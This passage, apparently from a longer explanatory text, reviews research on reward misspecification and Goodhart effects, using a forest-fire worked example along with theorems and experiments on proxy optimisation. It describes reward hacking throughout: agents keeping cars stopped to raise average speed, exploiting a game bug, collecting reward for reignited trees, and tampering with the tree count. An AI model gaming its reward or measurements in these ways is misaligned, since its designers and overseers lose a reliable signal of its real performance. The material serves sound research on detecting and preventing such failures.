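If an agent starts with five hours on the trees and gradually increases its tree count, the total benefit rises at first, peaks at 20 hours and then falls. The last hour that the agent shifts from the village to the trees saves about half a tree and causes 20 points of damage.

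Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. Their proof is by contradiction. If the agent settled on a state with an hour still going to the village, it could raise the count by moving some of that hour to the trees, so the state would not be final.

This alone does not prove harm, since the village might be empty. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. The main condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy it, given some technical conditions. If some omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy pushes the person's utility below any chosen level. Without the main condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct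 an incomplete proxy for which this result is not guaranteed.

The tree count breaks several of the assumptions. It has a maximum, whereas the theorems require a proxy that always rises when one of its attributes does. If better equipment let the crews save all 100 trees in 60 hours, the other 40 hours could not raise the count. The agent would get the same reward whether it sent those crews to the village or left them idle, so any protection the village got would be accidental.

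The model also assumes that giving up some protection for the village always frees resources to protect trees. But a firebreak can protect both. Moving from plan A to plan B saved ten trees and two lives, and an agent rewarded only for saving trees would still cut that firebreak. The argument applies once the agent has used up such opportunities and can save more trees only by taking crews away from the houses.

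The harm is also limited, because a village cannot lose more than everything it has. It can still be large: in the table, the total benefit never falls below 100, but that is 124 points below the best split. The fact that trees come in whole numbers matters less, because training maximises the expected count, and a few more minutes of work can raise the chance of saving a tree without guaranteeing it.

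In the model, an incomplete reward is safe if the agent has to keep the omitted attributes fixed, because any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. With 80 hours reserved for the village, an agent that maximises the tree count would spend the other 20 on the trees and reach the best split in the table. But the designer has to know what to reserve, and with many unstated concerns this may be as hard as writing a complete reward.

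The designer can also change the reward as conditions change. With five hours on the trees, one more hour saves about two trees and takes about one point from the village, so the tree count is still a good guide. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close to the starting point, rewarding whichever attributes currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use helps. The designer must then change the reward or stop the agent in time, in this case at 20 hours. The proof also assumes that the agent wastes nothing. If it might wreck the village for a negligible gain in trees, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

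### How extreme errors decide the outcome

In the crew-hours model, the reward and the goal differ for a clear reason. Other researchers treat the difference as random error and ask what happens when someone selects only the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the answer depends on the tails of the error, or how common very large errors are.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value increases. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed: about one in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in a billion is more than six. Under a power law, which is heavy-tailed, errors twice as large might be only eight times rarer.

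*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as the true value plus an error and proves two results, both assuming that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, then as selection on the proxy gets stronger, the average true value eventually returns to what it was without selection. This happens because an extremely high proxy score then usually comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, strong enough selection can raise the average true value to any level. The later section on repairs covers the paper's main theorem, which is about penalties for leaving a reference policy.

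The noisy aerial counts from the first section illustrate this effect. The true number of trees and the counting error both had a standard deviation of 30. Of 100 stands, the one with the highest measured count has on average about 53 more trees than an ordinary stand. Suppose a software fault adds 1,000 trees to the count for one image in a thousand. A search of 100 stands will probably include no faulty images. A search of 10,000 will include about ten, and the stand with the highest count will almost certainly be one of them. That stand will have on average only about 33 more trees than an ordinary one, so the larger search gives a worse result.

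Stricter selection can also lower the average goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that plans' goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy adds an independent error that follows a power law. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value of the selected plans rises, then falls back to where it started. A poor plan needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. Among the plans that pass, the poor ones therefore tend to score higher. With exponential errors, the average excess is the same for all plans, and the average goal value levels off instead of falling.

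Their analysis suggests that strict selection may be safe only when the proxy and the goal are very highly correlated. With power-law errors, selecting a smaller share than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. This threshold is the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

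### Errors that depend on the goal

Assuming independence makes proofs easier, but the assumption does not fit the fire example. The plans that save the most trees often do so by endangering people, so the error in the tree count is linked to the damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and worked through two cases.

In the first case, the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising with stronger selection, however the two are correlated, although the correlation between goal and proxy within the selected group shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

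In the other case, large errors go with low values of the goal and the error follows a power law. Strong selection then drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the tail is lighter, whereas with independent errors heavier tails generally made matters worse. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by about four when the chance of exceeding a given error falls with the square of its size, and by about 16 when it falls with the fourth power. This single constructed example is enough to show that the outcome does not depend on the tails alone.

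| Error | Goal | Link between them | Average goal as selection gets stricter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Between 0 and 1 | None | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Power law | Between 0 and 1 | None | Rises, then falls back | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Normal | Normal, varies more than the error | Any | Keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Power law | Exponential | Large errors go with low goals | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

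Even errors that are light-tailed and average zero can spoil selection. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample that can be adapted to aerial counts. Suppose the count is exact for unusually sparse or dense stands but very noisy for stands within one standard deviation of the average. The highest counts then come almost entirely from ordinary stands that were overcounted. However strict the selection, the chosen stand is at most about one standard deviation better than average. Kwa and colleagues state that this advantage falls to zero in the limit. It actually approaches one standard deviation, but the example still supports their point because further selection stops helping.

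Kwa and colleagues also examined two learned rewards for language models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. But earlier experiments with rewards of this type had found that strong optimisation reduced true quality. They think this probably happened because error and quality were linked, whereas their theorem on light tails assumes no such link.

### Can a tree count have a heavy-tailed error?

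A tree count in a forest of 100 trees always lies between 0 and 100. If the damage is also bounded, so is the gap between the two, and a bounded quantity cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues point out that it can still be heavy-tailed in effect, if it can get very large and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well within its range. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case in their theorems, where the proxy becomes arbitrarily high with no benefit.

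Capping the tree count does not limit the damage a fire can do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that a measure without a long tail can still have a long-tailed error if the goal has one. For example, a plan could save 90 trees but let the fire into a large town, with damage of 50,000. The count would be ordinary, but the error, which is the gap between the count and the goal, would be enormous. If losses from fires follow a power law, even a capped tree count has a heavy-tailed error.

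Choosing the highest count might then lead to a disaster or avoid one, depending on whether the plans that destroy towns also save many trees. The theorems for independent errors can't settle this because the error here is mostly the damage itself. For the same reason, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their own discussion of such cases somewhat speculative.

A designer could cap the damage score too, but this introduces a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward would give it no reason to care about huge gains or losses. If damage from any one fire were capped at 500 points, an agent that had already let five civilians die would have no reason to save a sixth.

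A running total of extinguished trees is easier to exploit. If each tree can burn only once, the total cannot exceed the number of trees. If an extinguished tree can catch fire again, the agent can earn the reward for the same tree repeatedly, and only the length of the episode limits the total. An agent that extinguished each of 100 trees 100 times would collect 10,000 rewards while doing very little to protect the forest.

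Even without reignition, such a total can behave like a heavy-tailed quantity in a large forest. Suppose that a fire doubles in size every ten steps, and that an untrained agent has an even chance of putting it out in any ten-step period. Half of the fires at least double before they go out, a quarter grow at least fourfold, and an eighth at least eightfold. The share of fires that reach a given size halves each time that size doubles, which is a power law that holds until the fire runs out of trees. The largest fires bring the highest reward, as in the earlier example of an agent that waits, but they also do the most damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case has the same dangerous combination, although the exact distributions differ.

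### What the theorems assume about training

None of these proofs models how an agent learns. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about how training proceeds, so their theorem includes policies that no practical algorithm would find. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent eventually maximises the proxy. The results on tails mostly treat optimisation as drawing options at random and keeping those with high scores, whereas a learning agent improves its policy in small steps and may get stuck.

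A proof can therefore show that a harmful switch exists, or that harm is certain under stated conditions. How often agents make such a switch depends on which policies they find and in what order. Skalse and colleagues worry much more about policies with a high proxy reward and a low true reward than about complex policies with the opposite pattern, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. But they also worry about simple policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, because an agent may find these early and give its designer a reason to trust the proxy. Plan B is such a policy for the beginner in the worked example. Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring hackability by the chance that training reaches policies that the two rewards rank differently, and estimating that chance takes experiments.

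## Experiments with rewards that are wrong in a known way

To measure how often optimising a proxy does harm, researchers need a true reward they can compute, which real designers rarely have. So they write one, train an agent only on a proxy for it, and score the agent on both. If the proxy score rises while the true score falls, the researchers know that the proxy caused the fall, because they chose how it differs from the true reward.

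The wrong reward can come from a random draw, from a researcher who plants a particular mistake, or from an expert trying to get it right.

### Random rewards in small worlds

Karwowski and colleagues simulated four types of small environment: square grids with up to 14 cells a side, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees of choices, and environments with up to 512 states and random transitions. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random and used one as the true reward. They made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions, ranging from close to the true reward to almost unrelated to it.

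The experiment needs a measure of how wrong a proxy is, a way to vary how hard the agent optimises it, and a measure of the damage. Suppose, for example, that a fire crew has 12 hours to divide between the forest, the village and rest. An hour in the forest saves two trees. An hour at the village saves one, because the firebreak there shields some of the forest. The true benefit is one point for each hour in the forest and two for each hour at the village. Rest adds nothing to the tree count or the true benefit.

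Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards as an angle. They write each reward as a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, and remove the part that cannot affect how policies rank. For the crew, this means subtracting the average, since an extra point for every hour, however the crew spends it, does not change how plans rank. The tree count (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, −1), and the benefit (1, 2, 0) becomes (0, 1, −1). The angle between these two vectors is 60°. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order at 0° and in opposite orders at 180°.

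They set the optimisation pressure with α, which controls how randomly the agent acts. In one of their two methods, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the best return the agent can get after taking that action. The agent chooses almost at random when α is very large, and almost always takes the action that is best for the proxy as α shrinks towards zero. The other method adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, and it gives the same results for this crew.

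| α | Forest hours | Village hours | Rest hours | Trees saved | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 18.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.3 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 12.4 |
| Near zero | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |

Karwowski and colleagues measure damage by the drop height, which is the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure. They first rescale the true return so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The crew's benefit peaks at 13.9 and ends at 12 on a scale from 0 to 24, so the drop height is about 0.08.

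The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Karwowski and colleagues fairly call this common but not universal, although elsewhere in the paper they say that it happens "with high probability". The percentage depends on the mix of proxies and environments they chose, and it counts even very small drops. In follow-up tests on environments with random transitions, the average drop estimated from the fitted lines was about 3% of the range or less, including cases with no drop.

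In those tests, Karwowski and colleagues varied one feature at a time. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger drops, but distance explained only about 8% of the variation. Drops caused by closer proxies usually came later in the optimisation. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards also lost more. The fitted average drop rose from about 0.3% of the range when only the next step's reward counted to about 1% when later rewards were hardly discounted. The number of states made no detectable difference.

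### Where the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues use the map from the previous section to explain the rise and fall. On that map, each policy is a point and each reward is a steady slope.

Each point is a policy's list of discounted visit counts, and the points fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. The corners are policies that never choose at random. For the crew, the shape is a triangle whose corners are all 12 hours in the forest, all 12 at the village and all 12 at rest. Training on the tree count moves the policy through the triangle towards the corner where that count is highest.

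Suppose the agent starts in the middle, with four hours on each activity, and always moves in the direction that raises the tree count fastest. At first this is the tree count's own direction, (1, 0, −1), so the agent moves hours from rest to the forest and leaves the village's hours alone. The tree count and the true benefit both rise, as they always do at first if the agent starts away from the edges and the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°.

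The crew then runs out of rest hours, which puts the agent on an edge of the triangle. It can still raise the tree count, but only by moving along the edge, which takes hours from the village and lowers the true benefit.

| Point on the path | Forest hours | Village hours | Rest hours | Trees saved | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Edge | 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
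| End | 12 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 12 |

Along an edge, the true return can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the edge. In the crew's triangle, the second angle is 30°, so if the true reward had been within 30° of the tree count, the benefit would not have fallen on the way to the final corner.

A realistic environment has many more faces than a triangle has edges, and the path changes direction each time it meets a new one. As the path bends further from the proxy's direction, the agent gains less proxy return for each unit of distance it moves. At each bend, the path may turn in a direction that lowers the true reward, and this risk is greater at later bends. This explains why a proxy can be a good guide early in training and a bad one later, even if the reward function and the environment stay the same.

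Karwowski and colleagues expect most real training methods to follow this path roughly, because most improve the policy in small steps towards higher reward. But an agent that explores badly may never reach the face where the problem starts.

### Stopping before the turn

If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer should stop before the first step for which

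gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain per unit of distance

This inequality holds exactly when at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued. The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse the inequality, so anyone using the rule should follow the formula in the theorem.

For the crew, moving four hours from rest to the forest gains eight trees, the steepest possible rate. Moving four hours from the village to the forest covers the same distance in the triangle but gains only four trees, half that rate. With θ at 60°, sin θ is about 0.87, so the rule stops the agent at the edge, where the benefit peaks at 16.

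The rule is pessimistic because it protects against every true reward within the angle. Suppose instead that the village is empty and another fire is coming, so an hour in the village is worth nothing, an hour of rest is worth one point, and an hour in the forest is worth two. This true reward is also 60° from the tree count, but on the other side. The return would be 16 points at the edge and 24 at the final corner, so stopping at the edge would give up a third of the possible return. No other division of the 12 hours guarantees at least 16 points under both rewards, which illustrates the proof by Karwowski and colleagues that the stopping point is the best in the worst case.

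In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented a drop in every case. But stopping early lost the agent, on average, about 10% to 44% of the true return, depending on the type of environment. The loss was smallest in the environments with random transitions, where half the runs lost almost nothing, and largest on the cliff grids. For runs where full training would have caused a drop, the fitted trend suggests that stopping early was worthwhile on average only when the drop exceeded about 21% of the range. They recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

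The guarantee also depends on the designer's choice of θ. The agent stops too soon if θ is too high, and the protection can fail completely if it is too low. For example, a designer who believed that the tree count was within 20° of the true reward would let the crew's agent continue to the final corner, and the benefit would fall back to 12.

Karwowski and colleagues also describe a way to continue training after stopping. When the stopping rule ends training, the designer gets a better estimate of the true reward, perhaps from expert judgement, and trains on that until the rule ends training again. They prove that this process ends at the best policy if the estimates get arbitrarily close to the true reward.

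### Planted mistakes and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested an older and simpler worry, that a more capable agent does more harm with the same wrong reward. They built nine proxies with three kinds of mistake, using simulators of road traffic, an epidemic and the blood sugar of a patient with diabetes, as well as the Atari game Riverraid.

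A weighting mistake gives the right quantities the wrong relative importance, like giving a civilian death 20 points of damage instead of 100. A mistake of concept, which Pan and colleagues call ontological, replaces one quantity with another that is meant to capture the same idea, like counting trees to measure damage. A mistake of scope measures only part of the area or period that matters, like counting only the trees visible from a watchtower.

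| Environment | Mistake in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weighting | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weighting | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for poor health | Weighting | No |
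| Epidemic | No political cost | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weighting | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Blood sugar | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell for one of the four weighting mistakes, three of the four mistakes of concept, and the one mistake of scope. This suggests that choosing the wrong quantity is more dangerous than getting a weight somewhat wrong, but nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish this.

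Pan and colleagues varied capability mostly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. The clearest failure was in the traffic simulator, where the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a side road. The true aim was a short average commute, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while large networks kept their cars stopped on the side road. The highway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

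The proxy was a reasonable guide for weaker agents, as the tree count was in the worked example. In four of the nine cases, Pan and colleagues found what they call a phase transition, a point where the agent's behaviour changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. They warn that extending a trend from smaller agents would not have predicted these drops. One explanation is that the best policy for a proxy can jump from one corner of the polytope to another after only a small change in what the agent can do.

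Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. In the traffic simulator, agents with finer control over acceleration got about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In the epidemic simulator, more testing gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The summary of results lists this Riverraid proxy as one of four harmless ones, so whether a proxy is harmful may depend on which kind of capability increases.

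More capable agents sometimes did better on the true reward. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible and used the normal game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, so they earned a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting.

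A low correlation between proxy and true reward does not explain most of these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation across 30 runs, early in training and again when the proxy reward peaked. It was usually lower at the later point but still strongly positive. Only the traffic agent that maximised average speed had a negative correlation.

### Whose reward is the true one?

In two of the five harmful cases, it is debatable whether the larger agent did worse. In the epidemic simulator, it did well on health and economic measures. It imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller agent and kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because Pan and colleagues included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before people could see many infections.

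In the blood-sugar simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. At those prices, the safer treatment cost more overall, though a doctor might still prefer it.

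Later researchers reversed the roles of the proxy and the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the expected cost as the proxy in the same simulator, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the task as putting the patient's health first. So the same agent could be a failure in one experiment and a success in another. The results depend on a judgement about what matters, just as the best plan for the forest depended on how much weight was given to a life.

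### Later tests of the same failures

Pan and colleagues used networks that are small by current standards, and their work is now more useful for its test environments than as a guide to how today's agents behave. Laidlaw and colleagues reused the traffic, epidemic and blood-sugar simulators and added a language-model task and a small grid. They compared each trained agent with a base policy, such as a standard model of human driving in the traffic simulator. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when an agent optimised the proxy, and the agent earned less true reward than the base policy.

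This is stronger evidence than a fall from an earlier peak, because it means replacing the ordinary behaviour with the trained agent would have made things worse. But we can infer little from it about how common such failures are, since most of these environments were already known to produce them.

The two papers that disagree with Pan and colleagues about blood sugar also reuse the traffic and epidemic simulators and a grid where the agent waters tomatoes. The 2026 paper trains its agents only on the proxy and scores them on both rewards. Its traffic policy has four layers of 512 units, or less than a million weights. These papers mainly test repairs, which a later section covers. They check that the failures can be reproduced with newer training methods, but they add little variety because they reuse the same few simulators.

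Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each agent's actions with those of one trusted agent that had acceptable results. No detector worked on every task. One gave a harmful agent a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one 88% of the time in the epidemic simulator, but only 57% of the time on the traffic proxy with a mistake of scope, where guessing would give 50%. Another scored 45% in the epidemic simulator, worse than guessing. The samples were small, with 10 to 23 agents per task, and one of the researchers labelled the agents as acceptable or problematic.

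### Rewards that experts wrote

Random and planted mistakes may not resemble the ones designers make. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts write rewards for a task with a known measure of success. Designers usually work by trial and error, changing the reward until the agent behaves acceptably. In a survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving projects whose authors described how they designed their rewards.

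The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent tries to avoid hunger on as many of its 200 steps as possible, and the true measure is the number of steps on which it succeeds. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It must then return to the water to drink. A designer writes the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

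Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 such rewards by computer, leaving out those that were obviously wrong. They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method, and changed only the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward avoided hunger on about 1% to 5% of their training steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and on about 22% to 25% with a discount factor of 0.8.

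A reward that did well with one discount factor or learning rate was hardly more likely than average to do well with another. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that a randomly chosen pair of rewards keeps its order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect for a smaller set of 107 rewards, although the correlation between two related algorithms was somewhat higher, at 0.25. Chance differences between training runs would also lower these correlations, since each score averages only ten agents, but when Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme comparisons many more times, the differences remained.

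They then asked 30 people to design a reward, choose an algorithm and train the best agent they could in an hour. The participants came from four American research universities. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and seven were advanced undergraduates with relevant experience, so "expert" covers a wide range of experience. Each participant received $40 and could win another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

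Booth and colleagues checked each reward by computing the best policy for it and testing whether that policy scored as high on the true measure as any policy could. In the easiest layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. In the hardest, with food and water in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that failed to encode the task. Participants knew that the layout could change, but those whose reward worked in the layout they got had little reason to look for the problem.

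The usual cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the scores would add up. Of the 30 participants, 83% reasoned this way at some point. One participant gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being thirsty but fed, and +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable, except perhaps for the last two. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only about a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty. Staying at the water earns a small positive reward without that risk. The per-step penalty for burning trees in the worked example has the same flaw.

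Only 30% of the participants said anything suggesting they had considered how rewards accumulate. Nearly all (97%) added extra rewards to help the agent learn, though every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone. In the computer tests, the true measure was the best reward for two of the four algorithms.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the experts, 15 of the 22 they could assess, had overfitted their reward to one algorithm or its settings. This figure is less convincing than the 53%, because a reward counted as overfitted if any earlier attempt by the same person did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant avoiding hunger on 20,000 more steps out of a million, or two percentage points. With several earlier attempts and three algorithms, many rewards would lose at least one such comparison. Some of the gaps were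 much larger, though. One participant rejected a reward that avoided hunger on about 14% of steps with one of the algorithms, in favour of one that avoided it on about 0.1%.

### From small grids to a forest

The main failure rates in these experiments measure different things, so they cannot be combined into one estimate of how often hand-written rewards fail.

| Experiment | Who chose the wrong reward | What counts as failure | How often |
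|---|---|---|---|
| Karwowski and colleagues | A random draw | True return rises, then falls as optimisation increases | 19.3% of 30,400 cases |
| Pan and colleagues | Researchers, deliberately | True reward falls with a more capable agent | 5 of 9 proxies |
| Booth and colleagues | Experts, by mistake | Best policy for the reward does worse on the task | 16 of 30 rewards |

The experts' rate comes closest to measuring ordinary design mistakes, but it comes from a single task and an hour's work. A team designing a fire-fighting agent would have longer to test its reward, but its task would be much harder and would have no agreed measure of success to test against. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having such a measure.

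Another gap is the size of the environments. Karwowski and colleagues found that the number of states had no effect, but their main experiment went up to only 512. A forest of 100 trees, each standing, burning or lost, has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible states, without counting the wind or the crews. A computer can find the best policy for the proxy exactly in a small environment, but in a large one an agent might miss the harmful policies or find ones that nobody thought to include in a test. The stopped plane in Riverraid was unexpected in this way, and it happened because the simulator was complicated enough to contain a bug.

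In most of these environments, the agent also cannot interfere with the measurement. For example, the agent on the food-and-water grid cannot change how the experimenters count its hungry steps. But a fire agent that can plant seedlings, or choose when the survey aircraft flies, can raise the tree count without saving a tree. An experiment can reveal this failure only if its designer includes those actions in the simulator.

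The researchers can calculate the angle for the stopping rule because they wrote the true reward. A fire agency would have to estimate it, for example by asking experts to score a sample of simulated fires and comparing their scores with the tree counts. If the sample contained only fires fought by ordinary crews, where saving trees and saving houses usually go together, the estimated angle could be too small, and the rule would let the agent train for too long.

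## Wildfire simulators and what their rewards count

Wildfire simulators are more realistic than the small grids of the last section. They can include wind, slopes, bulldozers, aircraft and a village, and their designers had to decide which losses to count. No published case seems to involve an agent gaming a count of surviving trees, but several simulators use similar measures. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compared several rewards for the same firefighting team in a simulator called FLARE.

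| Study and task | What the reward or score counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Cells expected to burn | Cells cleared for firebreaks, people, houses |
| Moghaddasi, FLARE | How long each cell burns, up to a cap | Cleared cells, people, houses |
| Hyun and colleagues, fire suppression | Trees destroyed, agents lost | Civilians, houses, cost |
| Hyun and colleagues, full task | Trees destroyed, agents and civilians lost | Houses, cost |
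| Çetinkaya and colleagues | Burnt area, cost, emissions, casualties | The forest's later condition |
| *HIVEX*, aerial firefighting | Trees put out or wetted, water collected, fire near the village, the end of the fire | Trees that burn |
| *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* | Almost only trees put out | Trees that burn, the village |
| *HIVEX*, watchtowers | Resources at towers that a fire approaches | What burns |
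| *HIVEX*, tree planting | Where each seed lands | Whether a tree grows |
| McGregor and colleagues | Cost, timber, ecology, air quality or recreation, depending on the group | Deaths, houses |

Researchers use some of these measures to train agents and others only to score them afterwards. Leaving something out of a measure can change an agent's behavior if the measure is used in training, or hide that behavior if it is used only for scoring. Houses are the most common omission. Hyun and colleagues include buildings in their maps but have no term for them in their score.

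### Paying drones for each tree they put out

A small student experiment tested a simple reward for each burning tree an agent puts out. Two simulated drones flew over a 12 by 12 grid, where each fire started with four burning trees in the middle. A drone above a burning tree dropped retardant, which usually put out the fire. The students trained the drones on seven rewards with PPO, a common training method that changes the policy in small steps, and then tested each trained pair on ten fires that lasted up to 100 steps.

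| Reward | Trees burnt | Trees still burning |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each burning tree | 5.0 | 0 |
| Penalty for distance from the fire's edge | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Payment for each tree put out | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| Burning trees and trees put out | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| Distance, trees put out, and a penalty for staying still | 4.8 | 0 |
| All four terms | 4.8 | 0 |
| Burning trees and a penalty for staying still | 4.7 | 0 |
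| No training: fly to the nearest edge of the fire | 4.7 | 0 |
| No training: fly at random | 14.2 to 18.7 | 7.9 to 13.8 |

The burnt column includes trees that the drones put out, so even a perfect pair would score about four.

The reward for each burning tree put out performed worst of the seven, not much better than flying at random. It also has the flaw from the worked example, where an agent gets more reward by waiting for the fire to grow.

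But the poor result doesn't show that the drones learned to wait. Drones that had learned this well would let the fire spread and then put out dozens of trees. The trained pair put out at most 12, and some of those may have burnt out on their own. In the same test, random flight left 14.3 trees burnt, so training may have done little to raise even the reward. Counting the trees the drones put out would help show whether they gamed the reward or failed to learn, because an agent that games a reward earns much more of it.

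Results from the mixed rewards also suggest that the drones learned poorly. One of these rewards gave 1.2 points for each tree put out and subtracted 0.8 points per step for each burning tree. Leaving a tree on fire for two more steps loses 1.6 points, more than putting it out earns, so waiting lowers the total reward. Drones trained on this reward still left 6.2 trees burning.

Another mix had no penalty for burning trees. It gave one point for each tree put out, with smaller penalties for distance from the fire's edge and for staying still. A pair of drones put the fire out under this reward and left only 4.8 trees burnt, although they could in principle have earned more by following the edge and letting the fire spread to new trees. The distance penalty probably helped because it guided the drones from the first step, before they were close enough to earn points for putting out trees.

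These conclusions are tentative because the students trained only one pair for each reward, and chance affects the results. The random flight policy was the same in every test, but its average over ten fires ranged from 14.2 to 18.7 trees burnt.

The training method also mattered. With DQN, another standard method, the penalty for burning trees left 13.8 trees burnt and 21.9 still burning, worse overall than random flight. The distance penalty was the best of the three simple rewards under DQN. Booth and colleagues found that the training method mattered in a similar way in their food-and-water task. No trained pair beat the fixed rule on the small grid, and the rule beat all of them on a larger 17-by-17 grid.

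### Why a team score can teach too little

FLARE penalises burning, so letting the fire grow doesn't increase a team's total reward. But its agents learn slowly when they all receive the same penalty.

In FLARE, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a map of 64 by 64 cells for up to 100 steps. The burn score is the average over the map of how long each cell burns, up to a cap. The obvious training reward, shared by all agents, is the negative of the burning added at each step. Apart from discounting, maximising this reward is the same as minimising the burn score.

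Moghaddasi compared it with two rewards that differ between agents. The local reward counts the cells an agent treats that are burning or next to a burning cell. The difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent's treatment.

To compute an agent's difference reward, the simulator saves its state just before the fire spreads, then replays the step without that agent's treatment, keeping the other agents' treatments and the same random draws for the fire's spread. Suppose the fire adds 60 units of burning in one step and would have added 62 if one crew had not wetted a cell. The crew's difference reward is 2, and an aircraft that treated nothing gets 0. Under the shared reward, both get −60.

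Moghaddasi trained eight teams on each reward and tested them all on the same 30 new fires. Each score below is the mean for the middle four of the eight teams.

| Training reward | Burn score, main rules | Burn score, changed rules |
|---|---|---|
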